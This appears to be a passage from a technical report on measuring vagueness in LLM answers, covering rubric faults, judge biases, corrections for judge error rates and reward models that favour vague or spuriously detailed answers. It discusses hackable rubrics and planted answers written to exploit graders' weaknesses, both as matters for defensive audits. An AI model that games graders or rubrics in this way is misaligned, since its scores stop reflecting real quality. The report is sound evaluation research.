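In *RIFT*, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had three experts criticise 85 rubrics from five collections. GPT-5.2 turned the first critiques into a draft list of faults, which the experts revised over four rounds until they found no new ones. Their agreement on the final eight faults averaged a kappa of 0.64. The table illustrates these faults with invented criteria for the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?"

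| Fault | Faulty criterion | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The answer is clear and informative." | "It names at least two diseases or bodily functions that exercise affects." |
| Non-atomic | "It names a benefit, explains it and gives a weekly amount." | Three items, scored separately |
| Ungrounded | "Its figures are correct." | "Any weekly target for moderate activity is between 150 and 300 minutes, the World Health Organization's range for adults." |
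| Misaligned or rigid | "It cites five journal articles." | Delete, since nobody asked for citations |
| Missing criteria | No item concerns the truth of the claims | "It makes none of the errors on the attached list, such as fat turning into muscle." |
| Hackable | "It lists at least ten benefits." | "It gives three different benefits, each with a named disease or bodily change." |
| Low signal | "It says that exercise is good for health." | "At least one claim includes an amount, such as minutes per week or a reduction in risk." |
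| Redundant | "It is specific" and "It avoids generalities" | Keep one |

If a rubric is meant to catch vagueness, the first fault to look for is low signal, because a vague answer satisfies every generic criterion. Qi and colleagues suggest imagining three to five answers, from weak to excellent, and asking whether the rubric would separate them. A rubric is hackable if a poor answer could easily get full marks, which matters even more if a model will later train on the scores. A later version of RIFT adds miscalibrated weighting, with the example of a decision-memo rubric that gives five points for the right filename and one for the right recommendation.

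Human-written and model-written rubrics tend to have different flaws. The experts found misaligned or overly rigid criteria in 63 per cent of human-written rubrics and 20 per cent of model-written ones. Model-written rubrics more often had subjective wording (87 per cent against 53), bundled criteria (60 against 26) and low signal (40 against 21). The percentages appear to be based on about 19 human-written and 30 model-written rubrics, so they are rough.

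LLMs are not yet good at finding faults in rubrics. GPT-5.2's best result was an F1 score of 0.86 for detecting subjective wording. F1 combines the share of real faults found with the share of flags that are correct. But roughly three quarters of the rubrics had subjective wording, so flagging every rubric would score about 0.85. GPT-5.2's F1 score for detecting hackable rubrics was zero.

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, reached a similar conclusion with rubrics that physicians had written for HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers. Five LLMs inspected the criteria and judged between 11 and 30 per cent of them non-atomic, depending on the model. The models barely agreed on which criteria were faulty, with mean kappas of 0.08 to 0.30 for the various faults, but they agreed well on whether an answer met a given criterion, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88. LLMs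 thus seem much more consistent at applying criteria than at finding faults in them.

Dixit and Hosseini also measured how bundling affects scores. Suppose a criterion worth six points asks for at least one of heart disease, diabetes and depression, and an answer mentions only diabetes. The answer gets six points, but it would get two if the criterion were split into three worth two points each. If the original criterion asks for all three conditions, splitting it raises the answer's score from zero to two. In the medical test, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points on the conversations that contained them, and splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 19 points. The ranking of six models didn't change. So bundling may do little harm in a ranking, but it can badly distort an estimate of how common a fault is. Splitting isn't always right, however, because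 the physician may have meant for any one item on the list to be enough.

### Human-written against model-written rubrics

RubricBench has 1,147 pairs of answers with a human verdict on which is better. Zhang and colleagues ran the same judges on these pairs with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote itself, and with a human-written rubric. The table gives the percentage of the judges' verdicts that matched the human choice, where guessing would give 50.

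| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept hard pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, so the low figures in the first column don't mean that LLM judges are usually worse than a coin toss. On ordinary pairs, both the accuracy and the benefit of a rubric may differ considerably. The result is still relevant here because the hard pairs resemble a choice between a vague, tidy answer and a plain, specific one.

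The gap of 22 to 28 points between the last two columns comes from the content of the rubrics, since the judge and the procedure stayed the same. Sampling up to 32 rubrics per question, or having the model revise its rubric, didn't close the gap. The models' rubrics contained between 26 and 54 per cent of the human criteria, and more than half of their items matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched items hallucinations, though some may be sensible. In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric gave credit for asking about the rate, but the model's rubric gave credit for correct arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3 per cent won.

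A good rubric doesn't prevent every error. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, both answers met every criterion, and the judge broke the tie for a reason that wasn't in the rubric. A program that added up the verdicts on each criterion would avoid the error in the first case and report a tie in the second.

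With only two criteria from a human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent with a full rubric of its own. Having someone spend an hour on a few criteria therefore seems more useful than adding more computing.

### Planting bad answers

A judge's worst errors may not show up when its grades are compared with people's on ordinary answers, because most of those answers don't trigger them. An audit therefore mixes answers with known faults into a set of sound ones and counts how many of the faulty answers the judge catches.

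In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a set for a model that grades answers to questions about images. They took 1,000 ordinary answers and constructed 1,000 abnormal ones, 250 in each of four categories. The grader normally receives neither the image nor the correct values for criteria that a program can check. The researchers also tested a version that received both. The table shows how often each version gave undeserved credit.

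| Planted answer | Normal grader | Grader that sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the question but gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Written to exploit the grader's weaknesses | 18.0% | 22.4% |

The two versions were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, at 95.0 and 94.6 per cent, so the difference would have been easy to miss without the planted answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that a grader given the correct answer tends to read it into the response. A text judge given a model answer could do the same. The percentages won't apply to advice or fiction, because these questions had reference answers.

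An audit set for the faults in this report might contain 50 specific answers and several damaged copies of each. One copy replaces the amounts and named diseases with phrases like "supports overall health". Another changes a date or reverses a finding, a third adds three paragraphs of padding, and a fourth answers a different question. The set must also include the undamaged originals, because otherwise a judge that flags everything would get a perfect score. If the judge catches 40 of 50 vague copies, the 95 per cent interval for its detection rate is 67 to 89 per cent.

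The padded copies are worth including because a judge can miss answers that are too long. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, the judge recognised 70 per cent of the answers that were too short but only 14 per cent of those that were too long. Its scores were also 0.17 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Does tuning change a judge's taste?

Judges are usually tuned models themselves. If tuning makes a model write more predictably, it might also make the model prefer predictable writing when it judges, and then more original writing would not score higher. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by evaluating two families of 7-billion-parameter models as both writers and judges at successive stages of training. OLMo-2 has four checkpoints (base, SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks) and Zephyr has three (base, SFT and DPO).

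Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To measure how predictable a story was, the researchers fed it to another model and averaged $-\log p$ over the story's tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each token based on the preceding text. This average is the story's surprise score, which is lower for more predictable stories. The model needs the writing prompt as context. Without the prompt, a story consisting of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 per token, compared with about 2 for a typical story, only because the model had no context from which to predict the subject.

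As judges, the checkpoints compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't follow instructions, so the researchers ended the text just before the letter of the winning story and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the results and fitted

$$p_x=a+b\,(s_x-s_y)+c\,(\log \ell_x-\log \ell_y)$$

where $p_x$ is the probability of picking story $x$ over story $y$, $s$ is the surprise score and $\ell$ the length. A negative $b$ means that the judge leans toward predictable stories, and a positive $c$ means that it leans toward long ones.

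They also checked each judge's basic competence by requiring it to prefer a story to the same words in random order at least 80 per cent of the time.

| Checkpoint | Surprise score of its stories | Slope $b$, asked which is "better" | Prefers intact story, asked "better" | Prefers intact story, asked "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
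| OLMo-2 DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 24.9% lower | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 24.0% lower | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

The writing became more predictable in both families. The table scores each family's stories with the other family's base model, and by that measure the whole drop came with SFT. Relative to its base model, each family's final model predicted the SFT stories better than the base stories, and the DPO stories better still, on all ten prompts. Part of this trend is expected, because a model predicts its own writing well. But the trend also holds between OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories, which neither scoring model wrote.

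When the tuned judges were asked which story was better, the estimated shift toward the predictable story was less than one percentage point for every judge. The test used only ten prompts, so the true shift could be somewhat larger, with an upper limit of 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differ most.

Length had much larger effects. When the question was which story was more creative, judges in both families favoured long stories more strongly after tuning. When the question was which story was better, Zephyr's slope $c$ rose from 0.071 to 0.175, while OLMo-2's fell from −0.069 to −0.158, which means its preference for short stories grew. If the logarithm is the natural one, a story twice as long gains about 12 points of probability with Zephyr's DPO judge and loses about 11 with OLMo-2's final judge. So it isn't safe to assume that a judge favours long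 answers. Display order also mattered more after tuning. Under the "creative" question, swapping the two stories changed the probability by an average of 15 points for both base models, 37 for OLMo-2's final model and 21 for Zephyr's DPO model.

All the tuned judges failed the check when asked which story was more creative, and Zephyr's SFT judge picked the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that this judge responds to "creative" as if it meant "unusual". Every judge passed when asked which story was better. Even with that wording, none could reliably tell a story that fitted the prompt from one written for another prompt (50 to 70 per cent correct), so relevance needs its own criterion.

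Each pair in the study compared stories from two different training stages, which makes a preference for unpredictable stories hard to distinguish from a preference for earlier-stage ones. The authors tried to remove this confound by building pairs from a single model that differed only in predictability, but they couldn't. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't change the surprise score. Raising the temperature to 1.3 increased the score but also produced stories that contradicted themselves, and choosing the least predictable of its ordinary stories had a similar drawback. Reading blind, the two authors preferred the more predictable story in 6 of 8 pairs. A judge that gives surprising text lower scores may be responding to its lower coherence.

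The result covers small models and ten prompts, and the stories stopped at 220 tokens, which cut some off mid-sentence. No judge was given stories from its own model family, so the study doesn't test whether judges favour their own writing. Users of such judges can apply the result by showing every pair in both orders, checking how length affects their particular judge, and trying the question's wording on scrambled text first.

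### Correcting a count for the judge's errors

Suppose an audit shows that a judge catches 80 per cent of vague answers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. If it then flags 150 of 1,000 answers, the true rate of vague answers is about 7 per cent, not 15. With 71 vague answers, the judge would catch 57 and wrongly flag 93 of the other 929, so more than half of its 150 flags would be wrong.

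The general formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of vague answers, $q_1$ the share of vague answers that the judge flags (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the share of sound answers that it passes (its specificity). The rate it reports is

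$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}=\frac{0.15+0.90-1}{0.90+0.80-1}=\frac{0.05}{0.70}\approx 0.071$$

This judge's raw count is right on average when a third of the answers are vague, too high when fewer are, and too low when more are. If 60 per cent of the answers were vague, the judge would label 52 per cent as vague.

The corrected figure has a margin of error because $q_0$ and $q_1$ are themselves estimated from human-labeled answers. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines this uncertainty with the uncertainty in the judge's count. The table compares a simple version of the formula, applied to the example, with other uses of the same 200 human labels.

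| Use of 200 human labels | Margin around 7% |
|---|---|
| Estimate the judge's error rates from 100 vague and 100 sound answers | ±8.5 points |
| The same, from 40 vague and 160 sound answers | ±7.0 points |
| Label 200 random answers and ignore the judge | ±3.6 points |
| Label 100 of the flagged answers and 100 of the others | ±2.7 points |

The second row follows Lee and colleagues' advice to assign more labels to the group that adds most to the uncertainty. Here that group is the sound answers, because a small error in the false-alarm rate is multiplied by 929 answers and outweighs all other errors. Ignoring the judge and using only human labels still works better. For a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer, Lee and colleagues' condition implies that the correction beats human labelling alone only if that accuracy exceeds about 85 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy,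 the correction is better when the true rate is between 17 and 83 per cent. None of the seven judges they tried on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

The last row uses the judge only to sort the answers into flagged and unflagged piles. People find the share of vague answers in each pile, and the estimate weights each share by the size of its pile. Only one or two of the hundred unflagged answers are likely to be vague, so the 2.7 is approximate. The labels must come from the same collection of answers as the count. The Rogan-Gladen formula stays valid even if the labelled set has a different share of vague answers, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. Planted answers may break that condition, since an artificially vague answer is probably easier to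 spot than a natural one.

Comparing checkpoints is riskier still, because a judge may make different errors on each. Suppose 30 per cent of answers are vague both before and after preference tuning, but the tuned model's headings make its vague answers harder to recognise, so the judge catches only 60 per cent of them instead of 80. If the judge also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other answers at both checkpoints, it flags 31 per cent of all answers as vague before tuning and 25 per cent after. Correcting both figures with the first checkpoint's error rates gives 30 and 21 per cent, which increases the false improvement from 6 points to 9.

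*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real models. It measures a judge's quality as $J=q_0+q_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions with an answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95 per cent interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

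PPI++, the method that did best in Fiedler's tests, starts from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge only to reduce noise, so it falls back on the human labels when the judge is poor. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead, at about 15 points. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly tied, the difference in $J$ was within the margin of error, yet the shared correction still produced a false gap of 9 points. A similar $J$ on both checkpoints therefore doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will compare them accurately. Fiedler recommends publishing each model's sensitivity, specificity and $J$ with intervals, along with the number of human labels and whether the models shared them.

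## Detecting vague answers

Any estimate of how often a model is vague relies on human labels, so labellers need a repeatable way to recognise vague answers. The main difficulty is that vagueness is easy to confuse with brevity, hedging and refusal to take a side. These can also be faults, but an answer that has them may still be definite enough to use and check.

### Three questions for each sentence

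Three tests separate these cases fairly well: whether the sentence could answer a different question, whether it could be false, and whether the reader could act on it. The table applies them to invented replies to questions about exercise.

| Reply | Fits another question? | What would make it false? | What could the reader do? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Staying active supports your overall wellbeing." | Yes, with "sleeping well" as the subject | Almost nothing | Nothing in particular | Vague |
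| "150 minutes of brisk walking a week." | No | A different official target | Plan a week | Short but specific |
| "Exercise may slow memory loss in old age, but trials disagree." | No | Trials that all agree | Look up the trials | Hedged but specific |
| "Cycling is easier on the knees and running is better for the bones." | No | Evidence that cycling builds as much bone | Choose by their own weak point | Neutral but specific |
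| "The best exercise depends on your individual needs." | Yes, with "mattress" or "diet" | Almost nothing | Nothing in particular | Neutral and vague |

Readers can record the number of definite claims and the number of words separately, so that brevity does not affect the verdict. A ratio of the two would rank one good sentence above a page with ten definite claims and some padding. An LLM judge needs a similar check, using pairs where the longer answer only adds filler and pairs where the shorter answer is cut off. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), the judges picked the complete answer over the truncated one 88 to 100 per cent of the time. On the padded pairs, the two Gemini judges and Llama leaned toward the longer answer, Claude leaned slightly toward the shorter, and GPT-4o was roughly neutral.

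Deleting the hedge from a sentence shows whether the hedge made it vague. "Exercise may support wellness" becomes "exercise supports wellness", which is just as vague, so the hedge wasn't the problem. A hedge can also be correct. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that write research reports and found that, by its measure, at least 22 per cent of each system's main conclusions were materially stronger than the cited documents allowed. A rubric that penalises every "may" would make this overstatement worse. A neutral answer can be judged by whether it names what the choice depends on.

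Asking whether a reader could act on a sentence is most useful for advice, and research on peer review has developed this test in some detail. The rubric in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) defines a reviewer's suggestion as concrete if the authors know exactly how to apply it, and vague if they still don't know how to carry it out. *RbtAct* (2026) tells its LLM judge to prefer comments that specify what to change, where and how, with a result that someone can verify. By that standard "be more active" fails and "walk for ten minutes after lunch and dinner" passes. But a sentence can be specific without giving the reader anything to do, such as one about a 1953 study of bus crews. Fiction also can't be false in the ordinary sense, so stories have to be judged mainly by the first question.

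One automatic test for vagueness is to change a detail in the prompt and measure how much the answer changes. *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) collected answers to 1,412 questions about natural hazards and infrastructure, then changed the hazard or the place and asked again. Gemini 2.5's answers changed less than GPT-4o's, and the paper took this as a sign that they were more generic. *SCORE* also had a model guess the question from the answer, after masking details such as the type of infrastructure, and measured how close the guesses came to the real question. This second test detects vagueness poorly. With Qwen3-8B as the evaluator, Gemini scored 0.83 for relevance and GPT-4o 0.73, although GPT-4o's answers were more specific.

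### How well raters agree about specificity

Shomee and colleagues also had ten people check 50 answers for four kinds of detail that the sources supported, with two people checking each answer. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) collected three opinions on each of 1,920 pieces of writing feedback from eight models, including whether a suggestion was specific to the story. In *PROMPT2BOX* (2026), four people compared 50 pairs of prompts, rather than answers, and said whether one was more, less or equally specific. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) reports how closely a fine-tuned Llama model matched people's 1-to-5 scores for review comments.

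| What the raters judged | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Names the hazard (Shomee and colleagues) | 92% | GPT-4o 88%, Qwen3-8B 88% |
| Names the place | 86% | GPT-4o 77%, Qwen3-8B 73% |
| Gives the intensity | 78% | GPT-4o 75%, Qwen3-8B 59% |
| Gives the timeline | 52% | GPT-4o 45%, Qwen3-8B 40% |
| Feedback is specific to this story (Rashkin and colleagues) | Alpha 0.61 | Not tested |
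| Which prompt is more specific (*PROMPT2BOX*) | 45% (chance: 33%) | GPT-5.1-mini 56% |
| Authors could act on the comment (*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*) | Not given | Weighted kappa 0.51 |
| Comment refers to a specific part of the paper | Not given | Weighted kappa 0.53 |

Krippendorff's alpha resembles kappa but allows more than two raters, and weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The plain agreement percentages don't correct for chance.

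People agree most when the question names a particular kind of detail that they can quickly check for in the text. They agree least on a general comparison, as with the prompts, but only one of the 50 pairs split the four raters evenly between "more specific" and "less specific". Another 13 split evenly between "equally specific" and one of the other two options, so much of the disagreement was about whether a difference was large enough to mention. The story raters agreed more on specificity than on whether a suggestion would improve the story, where alpha was 0.40. But their sample included two weak models whose suggestions they often found generic, and obvious cases raise agreement. Raters may find two checkpoints of one model harder to tell apart.

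The scoring rule can also hide vagueness that every rater noticed. *SCORE* counts a detail only in the claims that mention it, so an answer that names the right hazard but gives no place, date or intensity gets full marks. To catch vague answers, the rule would have to treat a missing detail as a failure whenever the question calls for that detail.

LLM judges can also mistake vague answers for factual errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers. In 10.8 per cent of all cases, the judge failed an answer that people had passed, and in 0.9 per cent it passed one that people had failed. Some of the answers it failed were consistent with the facts but underspecified. Without a separate label for vagueness, such a judge would overcount factual errors.

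### Rewriting answers twice

If a model has become vaguer after preference tuning, the reward model or the LLM judge that supplied the preferences is an obvious suspect. Ordinary answers are bad evidence against it, because a vague answer usually differs from a specific one in length and layout as well. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs that were meant to differ in one feature only. They borrowed the method, called RATE, from Reber and colleagues. For vagueness it works as follows:

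1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites its answer to sound comprehensive, touching on a wider range of aspects without enough detail about any. This is the vague version.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the vague version to be concrete, going deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. This is the specific version.
4. The judge compares the two rewritten versions. The original answer plays no further part.

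The second rewrite controls for unintended changes, which a rewriter always makes. It may polish a clumsy phrase or add a favourite word, and if the rewrite were compared with the original, a preference for polish would be mistaken for a preference for vagueness. When both versions are rewrites, these changes should appear in both and roughly cancel.

The researchers did this for five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), with 100 queries for each. Three people voted on every pair, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

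Two numbers summarise the results. For pair $i$, let $\Delta s_i$ be the vague version's reward minus the specific version's, and let $h_i$ be 1 if the human majority preferred the vague version and 0 otherwise. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]$ is 1 if the model preferred the vague version and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ pairs,

$$\mathrm{Skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0],\qquad \mathrm{Miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\,\big|$$

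Skew is how often the model prefers the vague version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. Suppose that, out of ten pairs, the model prefers the vague version in eight, people prefer it in three, and both prefer it in two. Skew is then 80%. Miscalibration is 70%, because the model alone prefers the vague version in six pairs and people alone prefer it in one.

| | People prefer vague | People prefer specific |
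|---|---|---|
| Model prefers vague | 2 | 6 |
| Model prefers specific | 1 | 1 |

The model's skew is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for people. The model and the people disagree on 6 + 1 = 7 of the 10 pairs, so miscalibration is 70 per cent. Both numbers are needed because a model can choose a feature as often as people do, but in different pairs. This happened with sycophancy, where the reward models' skew was similar to people's but miscalibration was about 41 per cent.

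On the real pairs, the reward models chose the vague version about 61 per cent of the time, and their miscalibration for vagueness was above 50 per cent. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent miscalibration on average, whatever people preferred. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the reward models may not have been worse than chance, but they were no use for predicting which answer people would prefer. Miscalibration for jargon was also above 50 per cent, but for list structure it was only about 13 per cent, because people liked lists nearly as much as the models did. The LLM judges also differed most from people on vagueness and length.

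The size of the effect calls for some caution. The crowd workers who voted on the other four features lacked the background for the vagueness questions, so three of the paper's authors voted instead, knowing what they were testing. Their reported agreement of 85.7 per cent counts a two-to-one vote as two thirds, a formula under which random votes would average 75 per cent. The reported figure corresponds to unanimous votes on 56 pairs and split votes on 42, with two pairs left out for ties.

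Some of the reward models' apparent preference for vague answers could be a preference for lists. In the paper's printed example, the vague version is a series of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", while the specific version is in prose. The reward models also preferred the more structured version in 89.5 per cent of the pairs built to test structure. Removing the formatting from both versions before comparing them would be an easy way to settle this.

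Rewritten pairs can also help explain a single verdict. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the suspected feature to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one. It accepts the explanation only if the losing answer's score rises and the winning answer's score falls. When GPT-4o proposed explanations for three reward models' choices, only 35 to 38 per cent passed both checks. So even a plausible explanation, such as that an answer won because of its broad coverage, needs testing before anyone acts on it.

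### Why vague answers might win

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators let vague claims pass because they are harder to prove false, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose an answer makes eight specific claims, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and the annotator notices half of the errors. The chance that the annotator notices at least one error is then $1-0.95^8$, or about 34 per cent. For an answer made of eight platitudes, the chance is close to zero. An annotator who rejects any answer in which they notice an error would therefore favour vague answers even if they did not like vagueness.

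The paper doesn't test this explanation, and its analysis of the training data gives it little support. The researchers measured how strongly each of five features correlated with an answer being chosen. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. In the training data, annotators favoured lists and slightly favoured jargon, choosing the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one answer had it. For vagueness, however, the human correlation was about the same in the training data as on the rewritten pairs, where people tended to choose the specific version. If annotators had been too lenient with vague answers, that correlation should have been higher in the training data.

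Reward models may have learned to reward something that accompanies vagueness, such as broad coverage or headings, rather than vagueness itself. A direct test would give annotators three versions of an answer: one vague, one specific and correct, and one specific with a wrong detail. If vague answers win because annotators penalize errors in specific ones, the vague version should beat the version with the error far more often than it beats the correct one, and the gap should grow when annotators have time to look things up.

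### Training the preference away

To repair the reward models, the researchers created counterexamples. They took training pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague, and left the chosen answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models on these new pairs, using 1,000 for vagueness. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | 95% interval | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval |
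|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, but nearly all of the drop came from vagueness and jargon, the only features whose interval for miscalibration excludes zero. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the skew for vagueness almost as much, from about 61 to 38.5 per cent.

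Even after the repair, the reward models disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the vagueness pairs. The test may also overstate how well the repair works, since GPT-4o wrote the vague answers for both training and testing from the same rewriting instructions. The reward models could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's imitation of vagueness, which may differ from what a tuned model writes without being told to be vague. Naturally occurring vague answers, labelled blind by readers, would make a better test set. The researchers also didn't train a language model against the repaired reward models, so it is unknown whether doing so would make its answers more specific.

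The choice of questions also limits the result. Of the 100 vagueness queries, 78 were human-written questions about language processing research, and the other 22 were on similar topics. The researchers chose them because scientific questions call for detail, but someone who asks for a first overview of a subject may reasonably prefer breadth.

### Newer judges and the opposite error

The seven judges in the vagueness study are all out of date, and their successors do better on related tests. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores on RM-Bench, a benchmark where the worse answer in each hard pair has the more elaborate style. Two of the study's four reward models got 42 and 49 per cent of the hard pairs right. A later model in the same series, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, got 86.5 per cent.

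Style is different from vagueness, and other work on newer judges doesn't focus on vagueness either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models, three of them from the newer Skywork series, mainly on reasoning and knowledge questions. *BiasScope* (2026) describes a "specificity bias", in which LLM judges prefer detailed information even where general information would be more relevant.

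Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured this opposite bias. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove concrete details from the better answer and add figures or technical terms to the worse one. A stronger model then discarded any pair in which the edits seemed to have changed which answer was better, leaving 362 pairs. The researchers made another 351 pairs in which the worse answer sounded confident and the better one didn't. The table shows how often a judge that had chosen correctly in the original pair chose wrongly in the altered one.

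| Judge | Misled by added detail | Misled by added confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 35.3% |
| Auto-J-13B | 75.1% | 45.5% |

The first reward model in the table is also one of the four from the vagueness study. Those four usually scored the vague version higher, but this one can also reward spurious detail. The findings are compatible because the vague rewrites added breadth, while these rewrites added figures to an answer that was already worse. A repair that only penalizes vagueness might therefore teach a language model to invent numbers, so any test of such a repair should include pairs in which the more detailed answer is false.

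None of these studies of newer judges, including Zhou and colleagues', repeats the vagueness comparison, so a developer who relies on a current judge has to run it. A hundred prompts from the model's logs would be enough for a first look. The developer would also need people to check the facts in the specific versions, and voters who don't know what the test is for.

### Essays that take no side

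A refusal to take a side is easier to count than vagueness. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) measured it in essays by 100 people on whether money leads to happiness. The study randomly assigned 45 of them to write without a language model and gave the other 55 optional access to GPT-4o-mini. Of those 55, 27 used the model heavily and 28 used it lightly or not at all. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral.

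The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than among people without the model. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 30 to 51 per cent would be about that size. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs, so a satisfaction survey would not have detected the change.

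The study is weaker evidence about the model than about how people use it. Participants got access at random but chose how heavily to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay, and they might have written neutral essays without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. Another limitation is that the stance labels come from a single LLM judge.

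A neutral essay can still be specific. An essay about money, for example, can explain for whom extra income makes a difference, and up to roughly what level, without taking a side.

The paper's other experiment suggests that models don't always drift toward neutrality, and that the stance they drift toward depends on the topic. The researchers gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, with an expert's comments on each, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The models made larger changes, all in much the same direction, which the researchers interpreted as support for self-driving cars. Their examples include an edit that removed most of the listed objections from an opening that already favoured the cars.

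One can test how a model answers without a user's opinion to follow by having each checkpoint write about twenty essays on each of several dozen disputed questions, with no opinion in the prompt. Blind readers would record whether each essay takes a side and whether it names what the answer depends on. A second set of prompts would state an opinion and ask for an essay defending it. A model that stays neutral only on the first set may just lack a position to defend, but one that also weakens the position it is given in the second set is failing at the task.

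## Checking the facts in a long answer

A specific answer is better than a vague one only if its details are true. A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict of right or wrong doesn't show how reliable it is. The standard method splits the answer into atomic claims, single statements that someone can check without the rest of the text. The answer's factual precision is the share of these claims that evidence supports.

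### Five steps and how each goes wrong

Most versions of the method split the answer into claims, drop those that nobody can check, look for evidence, decide whether it supports each claim, and compute a score.

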